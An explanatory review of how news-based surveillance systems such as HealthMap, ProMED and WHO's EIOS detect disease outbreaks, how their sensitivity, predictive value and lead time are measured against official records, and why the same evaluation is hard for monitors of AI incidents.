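# Detecting AI incidents early from news reports, and the missing case counts

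## How news is used to detect outbreaks, and what an AI incident is

Event-based surveillance means looking for disease outbreaks in news stories, online posts and other informal reports, then checking whether the outbreaks are real. Public health agencies have done this since the 1990s, alongside the older routine of counting cases. More recently, a few organisations have begun to watch the news for harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a self-driving car crash or a fraud that used a cloned voice. People in both fields hope that journalists will hear of problems before any official body reports them. Researchers can test whether this happens with diseases because health ministries and laboratories keep their own records, but almost nobody keeps such records of AI harms.

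### Counting cases and reading the news

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term "indicator-based surveillance" for the older way of detecting outbreaks. WHO's *Risk Assessment Manual* (2012) describes it as the routine collection of predefined information about diseases, and gives the example of weekly surveillance for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness that can be a sign of polio. This surveillance depends on a case definition, the fixed criteria for what counts as a case. The criteria for acute flaccid paralysis are deliberately broad (roughly, any child under fifteen with sudden limp weakness, whatever the cause), because health workers would rather test too many children than miss polio. Clinics apply the criteria and report their numbers, and the total that an official body records for one place and period is the case count. Authorities often set a threshold in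 advance and respond when the count passes it.

That arrangement needs clinics, laboratories and a disease that someone has already anticipated. Its figures are often late or incomplete, according to *Digital surveillance in Latin American diseases outbreaks*, and they cover a limited number of known risks, so a new pathogen or a toxic contaminant can go undetected. Some of the problems are political. In *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009) list governments' fear of harming trade and tourism, the need to clear reports at several levels, and a general tendency toward caution.

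The spread of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003 made these weaknesses hard to ignore. According to *Epidemic intelligence activities among national public and animal health agencies*, health authorities turned to online media and expert networks for faster information. The first such systems were already several years old by then. The revised International Health Regulations, which came into force in 2007 and bind 196 parties, required countries to strengthen their surveillance and to assess, report and verify serious events.

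WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) defines event-based surveillance as the organised collection, monitoring, assessment and interpretation of mainly unstructured, ad hoc information about health events or risks. A newspaper report of unexplained deaths in one district is enough to start with, even without a diagnosis or a case count. Most of the information that comes in is worthless, so somebody has to sort through it.

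### The path of one news story

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO would handle a typical story. A media article mentions unexpected deaths, and an unusual number of people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea, in the northern province of "country X". An analyst at WHO headquarters finds it on a screening platform. An article has usually passed through a lot of software before an analyst sees it. The most detailed account of such software covers HealthMap, a system from Boston Children's Hospital. *Surveillance for Neisseria meningitidis Disease Activity and Transmission Using Information Technology* (Ahmed, Oviedo-Orta and colleagues, 2015) sets out HealthMap's steps, which can be applied to the country X article.

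HealthMap first collects reports by querying news aggregators such as Google News at regular intervals and taking in official feeds, mailing lists and submissions from its users. The queries are meant to catch nearly every outbreak story, and later steps remove irrelevant results.

Next the software extracts the disease and the place by comparing the text with dictionaries, which in 2015 covered about 250 diseases and more than 25,000 locations. It should identify the northern province easily, but it might have difficulty identifying the disease because the article names only symptoms.

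The program then filters the article for relevance. It breaks the text into single words and short runs of words, and uses tens of thousands of earlier documents to estimate which of five categories the article most resembles: breaking news, warning, old news, context, or not related to disease. Only breaking news and warnings go on the public map. The filter is meant to separate the country X article from, for example, a feature about the history of cholera, which may share a lot of its vocabulary. Keller and colleagues describe the general scheme as filtering first and extracting afterwards, but HealthMap runs its main filter after it has found the disease and place.

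The last automatic step removes duplicates. If a news agency writes a story and thirty newspapers run it, HealthMap receives thirty links. It scores how closely each new article matches earlier ones from a fixed period by headline, disease, place, date and category, and files close matches under the article it already has. Without this step, the number of alerts would partly depend on how many newspapers ran each story.

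Human verification takes longer. In WHO's example, the analyst suspects cholera, compares the article with other reports and the province's history, and finds that cholera does not normally occur there and that the share of patients dying is high for the disease. The article becomes what WHO calls a signal only after WHO's cholera specialists agree that it deserves attention. A signal is a report that may point to a real event but that nobody has yet verified. Analysts can also discard a weaker report or watch it for a week or two. WHO's country office then asks the health ministry, which confirms the outbreak the next day, and the signal becomes an event. *National Guidelines for Public Health Emergency Surveillance* (Proença, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) sets out Brazil's rules, which draw the line between signal and event at the same point.

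A closer risk assessment takes another two or three days. WHO then posts a notice on a closed website for governments and, if the outbreak keeps growing, issues a public report.

WHO uses "alert" only for an event that staff have verified and assessed and that calls for a response, while in HealthMap an alert is any single source, typically one web link. Studies of these systems mostly use the looser meaning, so when they find that an alert came before an official notice, they are comparing an unchecked report with a checked one.

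Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* that the country's disease control agency collected 99,945 items on its screening dashboard between June and October 2023. Its staff judged 2,844 of them to be signals and, after verification, 425 to be events that might threaten South Korea, or about one event for every 235 items.

### Where the people sit: ProMED, GPHIN and HealthMap

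The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), which started in 1994, relies almost entirely on people. Subscribers send in reports, most of them media articles, and specialists screen each one before it goes out. ProMED published about seven reports a day, according to Hartley, Nelson and colleagues (2010) in *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*. It now has 30 expert moderators in 24 countries, who also add comments, so readers get a short list that experts have already assessed.

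The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the Canadian government and WHO developed as a prototype in 1997, divides the work between software and analysts. As Keller and colleagues described it in 2009, the software fetched articles every 15 minutes and gave each a relevance score. Articles that scored above a threshold went straight into the database. The others went to an analyst, who could publish them, dismiss them or issue an alert. The system handled around 4,000 articles a day and translated them by machine, and analysts edited the translations.

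HealthMap, online since 2006, puts alerts on a public map as soon as its software has processed them, without waiting for human review. Analysts review the incoming material, fix misclassifications and feed the corrections back into the software, but a mistake can stay on the map until somebody notices it. ProMED posts are dated after human review, so a comparison of the two systems' speed should allow for the time that review takes.

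WHO's own platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), launched in 2017. It gathers and sorts text from public sources, and analysts judge the results. *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* puts the number of sources at around 15,000, and *Public health round-up* reports that the analysts are in more than 110 member states.

These systems also use one another as sources. HealthMap collects reports from ProMED and GPHIN, EIOS takes in reports from GPHIN, and ProMED has used HealthMap's web crawling since 2007. Two systems that report the same outbreak may therefore be relying on the same article.

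### How to score a monitor

Scoring a monitor requires a reference standard (often called a gold standard), an independent record of what happened. Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013) chose H5N1 bird flu for their test in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*, largely because it had such a record. Countries must report human cases to WHO and animal outbreaks to the World Organisation for Animal Health. The reference standard was the 29 events that these two bodies reported for March 2010.

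Three main measures describe how well a detection system performs. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real events. Lead time is the number of days by which an alert precedes the formal report of the same event.

| Place and disease | Monitor's alert | Official confirmation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
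| District A, cholera | 3 March | 13 March | 10 days |
| District B, measles | 20 April | 24 April | 4 days |
| District C, dengue | 9 June | 7 June | −2 days |
| District D, diphtheria | none | 1 August | none |
| District E, plague | 5 September | none | none |
| District F, cholera | 2 October | none | none |

Officials confirmed four outbreaks, in districts A to D, and the monitor detected three of them, so its sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%. Three of its five alerts matched a confirmed outbreak, so its positive predictive value is 3/5, or 60%. The three lead times average (10 + 4 − 2)/3 = 4 days.

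The dengue alert was correct, but it came after officials had announced the outbreak. When Barboza and colleagues measured detection under near-real conditions, they gave credit only for reports that came before the official one, and counted late reports and repeats against the system. Scoring the same invented monitor this way lowers its sensitivity to 2/4 and its positive predictive value to 2/5, but raises its average lead time to 7 days. Average lead time also leaves out the diphtheria outbreak, which the monitor missed, so a system that catches only the easy cases can look very fast.

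The table counts the plague alert in district E as false because no confirmation followed. There may have been no plague, or there may have been plague but no laboratory in the district to confirm it. Positive predictive value depends on how complete the reference standard is, and event-based surveillance is supposed to be most useful where official records are thin. The table can also give a monitor too much credit, because its confirmation dates are dates of publication. In WHO's country X example, the ministry had confirmed the outbreak days before any public notice. A monitor that raised an alert ten days before the notice may not have detected the outbreak before the people responsible for acting knew of it.

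The table omits specificity, the share of non-events for which a system correctly raises no alert. Calculating it would require a count of every time the system correctly raised no alert, and Barboza and colleagues found no way to establish that number for the internet.

Some evaluators have no proper reference standard and improvise one. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, tested Germany's use of EIOS against the 20 signals that the German team had reported over two weeks. A selection of 56 sources contained 15 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. They acknowledge that a different denominator would probably have given a lower figure, since a threat that nobody on the team noticed could not count as a miss. Their positive predictive value of 13.2 per thousand is not comparable with the one above because they calculated it per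 article (15 signals among 1,138 articles). *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* used ProMED's posts as an approximate gold standard for a set of detection algorithms. This is sensible for testing whether software can match experts, but ProMED also draws largely on the media, so agreement with it is weak evidence that an outbreak happened.

### Event lists and case counts

Researchers can test a news monitor against two kinds of official record. One is a list of confirmed events, each with a place and a date, like the 29 bird flu events or the confirmation dates in the table. The other is a series of case counts, such as the number of laboratory-confirmed infections each week.

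Sensitivity, positive predictive value and lead time are calculated from a list of events. The list shows almost nothing about the size of each outbreak, because an outbreak of twelve people and one of twelve thousand each take up one line. In the South Korean data, dengue accounted for 111 of the 425 events, but Kim and colleagues warn that the frequency of events does not indicate the number of confirmed cases. They suspect that regular government bulletins on a single outbreak in Taiwan inflated the dengue figure.

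Researchers can use a series of case counts to check whether the volume of news rises and falls with the amount of disease. They can also use case counts to calculate a rate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, counts meningococcal infections in ten states with around 40 million inhabitants and publishes the number per 100,000 people. Population is used here as a proxy for exposure, the amount of contact or use that could lead to harm. For cars, the equivalent would be miles driven. Without a measure of exposure, a rising count could mean either that the danger has grown or that more people have been exposed to it.

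Anyone with weekly case counts and a threshold can list when outbreaks began, but nobody can work out the number of patients from a list of outbreaks. A monitor can also be good at detecting outbreaks but bad at tracking case counts. For example, it might report every outbreak a week early while its story counts follow public fear of a disease more closely than the number of people who have it.

### AI incidents and the monitors that look for them

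The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published definitions for AI harms in May 2024. An AI incident, as OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives it, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems cause harm, whether directly or indirectly, through the way people develop or use them or because they malfunction. Four kinds of harm qualify:

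- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A driverless car running a red light at an empty junction is a hazard, but if it hits a cyclist, that is an incident. The definition of an incident would work reasonably well for deciding what belongs on an event list. As a case definition, it is much looser than the one for limp weakness in children, because it sets no minimum severity and includes indirect harm.

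The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Human editors assemble it mostly from news reports. One of its entries for September 2026 describes an AI transcription tool that reportedly added a false claim of illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record.

Every day, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to sort news events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that the results probably cover only some of the AI incidents and hazards worldwide.

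An intergovernmental body publishes AIM's totals, but they come from the news, so they are not case counts in the epidemiological sense and cannot serve as an independent check on how well the news reveals AI harms. The remaining questions are whether monitors like these can flag an AI harm before a formal report of it appears, and what anyone could compare their alerts with to find out.

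## Disease alerts compared with officially confirmed outbreaks

The most direct way to test a news monitor is to take a list of officially confirmed outbreaks and check when the monitor first raised an alert about each one. Several groups of researchers have done this, with widely varying results. Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*, report that monitors in earlier studies ranged from 20 days ahead of official reports to one day behind. Some of that variation reflects real differences between diseases and countries, but much of it comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

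### Seven monitors and 29 bird flu events

Barboza and colleagues scored seven monitors against 29 official H5N1 events, 14 in people and 15 in animals. They chose H5N1 because reporting it is mandatory. Besides GPHIN, HealthMap and ProMED, they tested Argus, which relied on human analysts at Georgetown University, and three fully automatic systems: BioCaster from Japan, MedISys from the European Commission and Puls from the University of Helsinki.

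The researchers tested the monitoring systems in two ways. The prospective test simulated the work of an analyst in March 2010. The researchers gathered everything the systems had picked up between 1 and 31 March that might concern H5N1, and counted an event as detected if one of these items appeared before the official notice. They could not extract GPHIN's data in a usable form, which left six systems and 788 items. For the retrospective test, they searched all seven systems by hand for the earliest mention of each of the 29 events, however old it was.

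| System | Events detected early, prospective test | Positive predictive value, prospective test | Events detected early, retrospective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 9 (31%) | 9% | 21 (72%) |
| BioCaster | 11 (38%) | 12% | 15 (52%) |
| GPHIN | no usable data | no usable data | 12 (41%) |
| HealthMap | 11 (38%) | 9% | 18 (62%) |
| MedISys | 11 (38%) | 3% | 16 (55%) |
| ProMED | 9 (31%) | 24% | 14 (48%) |
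| Puls | 11 (38%) | 14% | 11 (38%) |
| All pooled | 21 (72%), six systems | 3% | 27 (93%), seven systems |

Argus detected 9 events in the prospective test and 21 in the retrospective one, while Puls detected 11 in both. Part of the difference arose because the prospective test counted only stories from March 2010. If WHO announced a case on 4 March and Argus had picked up a newspaper story about it on 25 February, Argus would get credit for the story in the retrospective test, but the event would count as missed in the prospective one. Barboza and colleagues accept that their prospective detection rates are probably too low for this reason. The retrospective search had an unfair advantage, because the searcher already knew which cases to look for, whereas an analyst in March 2010 had to notice the same story among hundreds of others. A realistic figure for a single system probably lies between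 the two results, but we can't tell where from this study.

The predictive values are very low partly because the test counted late reports and repeats as failures. Of the 347 items MedISys collected, only 11 were the first report of a confirmed event ahead of the official notice. According to the researchers, the items that failed were often repeats or misclassified articles rather than reports of outbreaks that nobody had verified, so the low values do not mean that nearly all the alerts were false. A low value here mostly measures how much an analyst has to read. ProMED, whose moderators screen everything, had the best value, with only 37 items in the month.

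In the prospective test, no single system detected more than 11 of the 29 events, but six systems pooled together detected 21, so different systems were evidently detecting different events. The pooled systems detected 13 of the 14 human events but only 8 of the 15 animal events. In the retrospective search, six of the 29 events appeared early in only one system, and two appeared early in all seven.

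The study's abstract gives an average lead of 10.2 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 13.8. That figure comes from the retrospective test of all seven systems, not from the exercise that produced the 72%. For each event, the researchers used the earliest alert from any of the seven systems, which tends to lengthen the lead. Single systems averaged between 2.2 and 7.8 days. Nobody was pooling the seven systems at the time, and an organisation that wanted the ten-day lead would have had to read the output of all of them, about 37 items a day for this one disease.

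Barboza and colleagues warn against ranking the systems from these numbers, which cover one disease over one month. The paper's co-authors came from the institutions behind all seven systems, and most evaluations in this field likewise come from people who helped build or run a monitor.

### Who reported the outbreak first

Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, covered many more diseases and a much longer period. They started with 398 outbreaks that WHO had described between 1996 and 2009 in Disease Outbreak News, its series of public notices. They used ProMED's archive to find the first public report of each outbreak, and classed its source as governmental or nongovernmental. They analysed 266 of the outbreaks and excluded the rest, mainly because those had no estimated start date. Governmental sources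 came first in 163 outbreaks (61%) and nongovernmental sources in 103 (39%).

When nongovernmental sources were the first to report an outbreak, they did so a median of 23 days after it began, compared with 33 days when governments were first. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.200), and Mondor and colleagues attributed this to having too few outbreaks. That may be partly right, but after they adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, the nongovernmental delay was only about 5% shorter, with a confidence interval from 23% shorter to 18% longer. Even a larger study might therefore find little difference.

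The ten days are not really a lead time either, because almost every outbreak belongs to only one of the two groups. The study compares outbreaks that journalists and others reported first with a different set that officials reported first. If journalists tend to notice dramatic outbreaks, and those come to light sooner anyway, the gap could appear even if no newspaper had ever reported an outbreak ten days before a ministry did.

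Other writers give informal sources a larger share. Keller and colleagues, who helped build the systems they describe, report that GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. A 2001 article by Heymann, Rodier and a WHO team reported that WHO first learned of 65% of outbreaks from informal sources. Mondor and colleagues mention the 65% figure and say they did not find it in their own data.

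These figures probably measure different things. GPHIN collects newspaper articles, and some articles about outbreaks repeat what a health official has told a reporter. GPHIN can be the first system to pick up such an article, but Mondor and colleagues' rules would credit the official. The lists of outbreaks also differ, because WHO verifies some outbreaks that it never describes in a public notice. The 56% figure may be more useful to someone in Geneva who wants to hear about outbreaks quickly, but the 39% is better evidence on whether people outside government report outbreaks before officials do.

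In *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting*, Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015) found that informal reports came first in an even higher share of outbreaks, 70% of the 111 they could match. They collected the first outbreak reports that ministries, health agencies and international bodies put online between June and December 2012, including posts on Facebook and Twitter, and looked for matching reports in HealthMap's informal feeds, such as Google News and ProMED.

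Bahk and colleagues had started with 170 official reports, however, and left out the 59 that had no informal match because they wanted to compare pairs of reports. An estimate of how often the news is first should probably include those 59, which lowers the share from 70% to about 46%. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the informal reports relayed government statements.

Across the 111 pairs, the official report lagged by a median of only 1.26 days. In one pair that Bahk and colleagues call representative, the BBC reported seven cases of Legionnaires' disease in the English city of Stoke-on-Trent at 11:47 on 24 July 2012, and the UK's Health Protection Agency reported seven cases at 12:18. The BBC may well have got its information from the agency, since the two reports gave the same number half an hour apart. Another pair looks more like early warning. A local news site reported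 two cases of Marburg virus in Uganda on 19 October, and WHO reported three on 21 October.

Waiting for the official report also sometimes meant getting better information. In 61% of the pairs, both reports contained the same facts. Where the official report contained more, such as laboratory results or a higher count that later proved correct, it came a median of 6.78 days later.

### Whether the lead is shrinking

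Bahk and colleagues compare their 1.26-day gap with gaps of 16, 10 and 4 days in earlier studies, and suggest that officials have become faster. Mondor and colleagues' data lend this some support, since the delay before governments went public fell by about 6% a year. But the 16-day and 4-day gaps ended when WHO published something, while Bahk and colleagues' gap ended at the first post from any government-affiliated body. A ministry may announce an outbreak well before WHO does, so this change alone would have shortened the gap even if officials had become no faster.

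Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, give an idea of how much the choice matters. They worked out how long each stage took for 347 outbreaks from WHO's public notices, counting from the estimated start:

| Stage | Median delay from start of outbreak |
|---|---|
| Someone discovers the outbreak | 20 days |
| First public report | 32 days |
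| Laboratory confirmation | 36 days |
| WHO's public notice | 49 days |

The first public report comes about 17 days before WHO's notice, though this is the difference between two medians and only roughly estimates the typical gap. It also comes about 12 days after discovery, which Kluberg and colleagues date from the earliest sign that someone had come across the outbreak, such as a hospital admission or a laboratory result. A monitor that reads public sources can do little about those 12 days, because there is usually nothing to read yet. It could help between the first public report and whichever official step the researchers choose as the endpoint.

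In a third of the outbreaks, the first public report came from WHO, so news reports can't be credited with all of the 17 days. The median delay before the public heard of an outbreak was 43 days in Africa and 15 days in South-East Asia. Kluberg and colleagues found that this delay shrank by an average of 2.5% a year between 1996 and 2014, whereas an earlier study using the same methods found a 6.2% yearly decline up to 2009. They think that digital tools may have produced the early gains and that further progress will depend on local health services.

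### Monitors that read the official notices

Testing a monitor against an official list is difficult when the monitor uses that list as a source. Arsevska, Valentin and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Web monitoring of emerging animal infectious diseases*, when they compared PADI-web, their system for finding animal diseases in Google News, with ProMED and HealthMap's news feeds over the first half of 2016. They checked each system against 61 new outbreaks of four animal diseases that countries had reported to the World Organisation for Animal Health. PADI-web detected 27 of them, HealthMap's news feeds 26, and ProMED all 61.

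ProMED's main source for animal diseases is the World Organisation for Animal Health, so its perfect score mostly shows that its moderators read that organisation's notices. The dates fit this explanation, because ProMED's reports came an average of two days after the official notification for three of the four diseases. ProMED was early on average only for bird flu, by six days, and one alert 90 days before the notification must have raised that average a lot. Shen and colleagues warn that an alert so far ahead of the official report may concern a different outbreak. PADI-web, which relies on the news, was late for all four diseases, by an average of 2 to 12 days depending on the disease, although it picked up some bird flu outbreaks as much as eight days early.

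The same problem affects a more recent result from South Korea. Kim and colleagues report that the country's disease control agency, using WHO's EIOS platform, detected eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. The leads ranged from 5 days for bird flu in China to 41 days for dengue in Chad. But the researchers matched 15 events with WHO's postings, and the agency had learned of the other seven from WHO's website. Counting those seven as a lead of zero reduces the average to about 11 days. WHO also posted five events that the Korean staff had not classed as events, so the agency was ahead on 8 out of 20. Korean staff were looking for threats to South Korea, and may have had good reasons to pass over some of the five.

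Newer reviews do not establish how well news monitors perform. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* cites an early-warning system with a sensitivity of 83.3%, a positive predictive value of 76.9% and a median lead of 9.3 days, but that system combines several kinds of data, so the news's contribution is unclear. Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, combined published evaluations and estimated a positive predictive value of 36% (confidence interval 14% to 66%), but most of the systems drew on sources such as emergency department visits and telephone helplines.

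### SARS and COVID-19

Part of the reputation of news monitors comes from a few well-known outbreaks. According to Keller and colleagues, GPHIN detected an unusual respiratory illness in the Chinese province of Guangdong on 27 November 2002 and informed the authorities, including WHO. WHO declared the SARS outbreak in March 2003. Keller and colleagues present this as evidence of GPHIN's potential for early warning.

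Kluberg and colleagues use SARS as an example of a slow public warning. They write that the first reports came in 2003, more than two months after the first cases were discovered, when more than 300 people in China had already caught the disease. Their account and that of a GPHIN alert more than three months before WHO's declaration can both be right, because GPHIN sends its alerts to subscribers and not to the public. Together, they suggest that the alert did not lead to a prompt public warning.

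The lead time for COVID-19 was much shorter. Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, looked for the first relevant report in three systems. ProMED published one on 30 December 2019, a day before health officials in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. That report drew on posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, according to *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*. HealthMap and PADI-web found their first articles on 31 December, the day of the announcement. The earliest known patient had fallen ill on 1 December, so even ProMED's report came about four weeks into the outbreak.

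Stories like these start with a famous outbreak and trace it back to its first mention, so they leave out reports of strange pneumonias that were not followed by an epidemic. To judge how good a warning GPHIN's alert was, one would need to know how many similar alerts its analysts sent that year and how many of those preceded an epidemic. The stories also leave out outbreaks that the monitors caught late or missed. Kluberg and colleagues mention two that took months to become public: Middle East respiratory syndrome in Saudi Arabia, and Ebola in Guinea in 2014. Barboza and colleagues' 29 events are a small sample, but they are better evidence than SARS or COVID-19 because the researchers did not choose them for having been detected early.

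### Outbreaks that nobody confirmed

An official list contains only confirmed outbreaks. For an H5N1 case to be listed, a sick person or bird has to reach a clinic or a vet, someone has to send a sample to a laboratory, and the government has to report the result. Barboza and colleagues think it likely that WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health heard about only some of the real cases, but the researchers could not estimate how many were missing.

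As an invented example, suppose that a region has ten outbreaks and a monitor raises eight alerts, each for a different outbreak. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its true positive predictive value is 100%. Officials confirm only five of the outbreaks, four of which the monitor had detected. Researchers who count only confirmed outbreaks will calculate a sensitivity of 4/5, which happens to be right, and a positive predictive value of 4/8, which is half the true value. They will count the other four correct alerts as false and leave the outbreaks behind them out of the average lead time.

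The measured sensitivity was correct only because officials were equally likely to confirm outbreaks the monitor had found and outbreaks it had missed. In practice, WHO asks governments about outbreaks that its analysts have seen in the news. If this leads officials to confirm five outbreaks that were all in the news already, the monitor's measured sensitivity rises to 100%, although it still missed two of the ten. Comparing a monitor with an official list can therefore overstate both how often it raises false alarms and the share of outbreaks it finds.

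Arsevska and colleagues handled unconfirmed reports more carefully than most, putting signals they could neither confirm nor rule out into a separate category. HealthMap's news feeds produced nine such signals about African swine fever, a lethal disease of pigs, in Eastern Europe. The researchers also kept checking official records for six months after the test ended. Three of HealthMap's warnings concerned places that had no African swine fever at the time but reported their first outbreaks between July and September 2016. If the researchers had stopped checking in June, they would have had no official outbreaks to match with those warnings.

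Official lists can also include misidentified outbreaks. In January 2016 Georgia notified its first outbreak of bluetongue, a disease of sheep and cattle, but later that month reported that bluetongue was not the cause. Arsevska and colleagues kept the notification in their reference standard because they considered it important. PADI-web detected only this one of the four bluetongue notifications, so its 25% sensitivity for the disease is based entirely on a misidentified outbreak.

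In *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025) used EPIWATCH, a news-based system, to find 310 outbreaks of unknown cause, which no other global surveillance covers. Early warning may be most valuable for these outbreaks, but without an official list of them, nobody can calculate what share EPIWATCH found or how far ahead of official confirmation it was. Anyone testing a monitor of AI incidents would have the same problem with most of its alerts.

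Shen and colleagues propose using an "early detection interval" instead of the date of the official announcement. The interval begins with the earliest genetic evidence of a pathogen in a country and ends when routine case counts show a detectable increase. An alert within that interval could have given real advance warning, regardless of when officials announced the outbreak. For the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, they calculated intervals for 117 countries and found a median of 28 days.

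The method needs genome sequencing and regular case counts, so it works best in countries that already have good surveillance. Shen and colleagues could include 46 of 70 high-income countries but only 12 of 41 low-income ones. They have published the intervals for other researchers to use but have not yet scored a monitor against them. Results for seasonal influenza give some idea of how demanding a test based on case counts can be. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* found that HealthMap and EIOS picked up 73.5% of influenza outbreaks, but only 9.2% in time to help with early detection.

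## News volume compared with counts of disease cases

Comparing dates cannot show whether the amount of coverage follows the number of people who are ill. If coverage did follow cases, officials could use news volume to judge how fast an outbreak was growing while they waited for clinics and laboratories to report. Researchers have compared coverage with case counts for several diseases and found that the two matched most closely in the first weeks of an alarming new outbreak and much less closely over longer periods.

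### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010. The health ministry published daily case totals in batches, roughly one to two weeks late. HealthMap researchers compared the totals for the first 100 days with 4,697 HealthMap reports, leaving out articles that only repeated earlier ones, and with 188,819 Twitter posts that mentioned cholera. They calculated correlations, where 1 means two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

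| Period | News reports and cases | Twitter posts and cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October to 3 November (first wave) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 3 November to 1 December (Hurricane Tomas and after) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| All 100 days | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The correlations in the table assume that news and Twitter volume changed one day after the number of cases did, because that lag gave the best match. The news therefore followed the disease, and it gave a lead of up to two weeks over the official case totals only because the ministry took that long to publish them.

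In December the number of cases peaked for a third time, but neither news reports nor Twitter posts increased with it. Reporters may have lost interest by then. Until about 17 November, HealthMap's staff and partner organisations had also searched for extra reports from Haiti, especially in French, and added them by hand, so some of the later decline may reflect less searching. Less searching can't be the whole explanation, because HealthMap's staff had no influence on Twitter posts, and the correlation between those posts and cases fell even further. News coverage also tends to concentrate on larger cities, so a national total of articles may reflect conditions in the capital better than conditions in rural districts.

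The researchers also used the growth in coverage to estimate cholera's reproductive number, R, the average number of people each patient infects. Their formula was R = 1 + rT, where r is the daily growth rate and T is the average number of days between one infection and the next in the chain. Nobody knew T precisely for cholera, so they tried values from one to nine days.

Assuming a T of nine days, the ministry's data gave an R of up to 3.7 for roughly the first ten days, while the news and Twitter data gave up to 6.9. Under the formula, these figures correspond to growth rates of about 0.30 and 0.65 a day, so coverage was growing about twice as fast as the official numbers. The two sources agreed much better during the second surge in November, with ranges of 1.06 to 1.73 from the ministry and 1.04 to 1.51 from news and Twitter. The news and Twitter data overstated growth most when the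 outbreak was new, when officials would most want an early estimate.

### Dengue in Sri Lanka

Wilder-Smith, Cohn and colleagues (2016), in *Internet-based media coverage on dengue in Sri Lanka between 2007 and 2015*, describe HealthMap's coverage as "highly correlated" with the national trend in dengue. The only correlation they calculated was 0.52, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

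The test was also fairly easy. Wilder-Smith and colleagues combined the counts for every January from 2010 to 2015, every February and so on, then compared each calendar month's share of the articles with its share of the cases. This shows whether dengue and its coverage have similar seasons, but not whether a bad year for dengue produces more articles than a mild one. They point out that dengue and its coverage both rose sharply in 2009, but they could not include that year in the correlation because the ministry had published no case numbers for it.

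HealthMap could not process articles in Sinhala or Tamil, Sri Lanka's two official languages. It found 391 articles about dengue in almost nine years, 338 of them in English, while the country averaged around 35,000 cases a year between 2009 and 2013. With so few articles, chance could greatly affect the counts. Coverage of H1N1 swine flu, by contrast, rose sharply in 2009 and then fell. Wilder-Smith and colleagues suggest that WHO's declaration of an international emergency may have caused this pattern.

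### Influenza in 24 countries

*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* reports a much broader test. It compares weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed influenza in 24 countries, taken from WHO's FluNet database, with the number of influenza reports in HealthMap from 2013 to mid-2019 and in EIOS from late 2017 to 2019.

FluNet does not mark when an outbreak starts, so the researchers inferred this from the counts. They used Bayesian change point analysis, which divides a series into blocks, calculates the average and variability of each, and estimates the probability that the series really changed at each boundary. They dated an outbreak from the first change point as counts rose to the last one as counts fell. They then applied the same analysis to the news reports and checked whether the periods it marked matched outbreaks in FluNet.

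The news data showed 175 of the 238 outbreaks, but only 22 on time, meaning within two weeks of the start. The researchers chose two weeks because FluNet's figures usually take longer than that to appear, so an alert in that window could still have given officials new information. HealthMap detected no outbreaks on time in 12 of the 24 countries, and EIOS detected none in 19. In 15 countries, outbreaks were on average more than half over when EIOS detected them.

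The rule also counted an alert as a miss if it came more than two weeks before the outbreak, because the researchers assumed that such an early alert was a false alarm. HealthMap detected all seven US outbreaks, with an average of 94% of the outbreak still to come, yet only two of the detections counted as timely. The most likely explanation is that several of the others came too early. In that case, the low overall figure partly reflects news volume that rose too early, not just news that arrived late.

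HealthMap's positive predictive value ranged from 9% to 100% across countries, and that of EIOS from 0% to 100%. HealthMap did best in countries with a high human development index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, and it tended to detect outbreaks sooner where it had more reports. EIOS did better in countries further from the equator, where influenza has a clearer season. HealthMap collected few reports in 12 countries whose official languages it did not cover, but language did not explain the differences in performance. With only 24 countries, the researchers could not separate these influences well, and the factors they examined left much of the variation unexplained.

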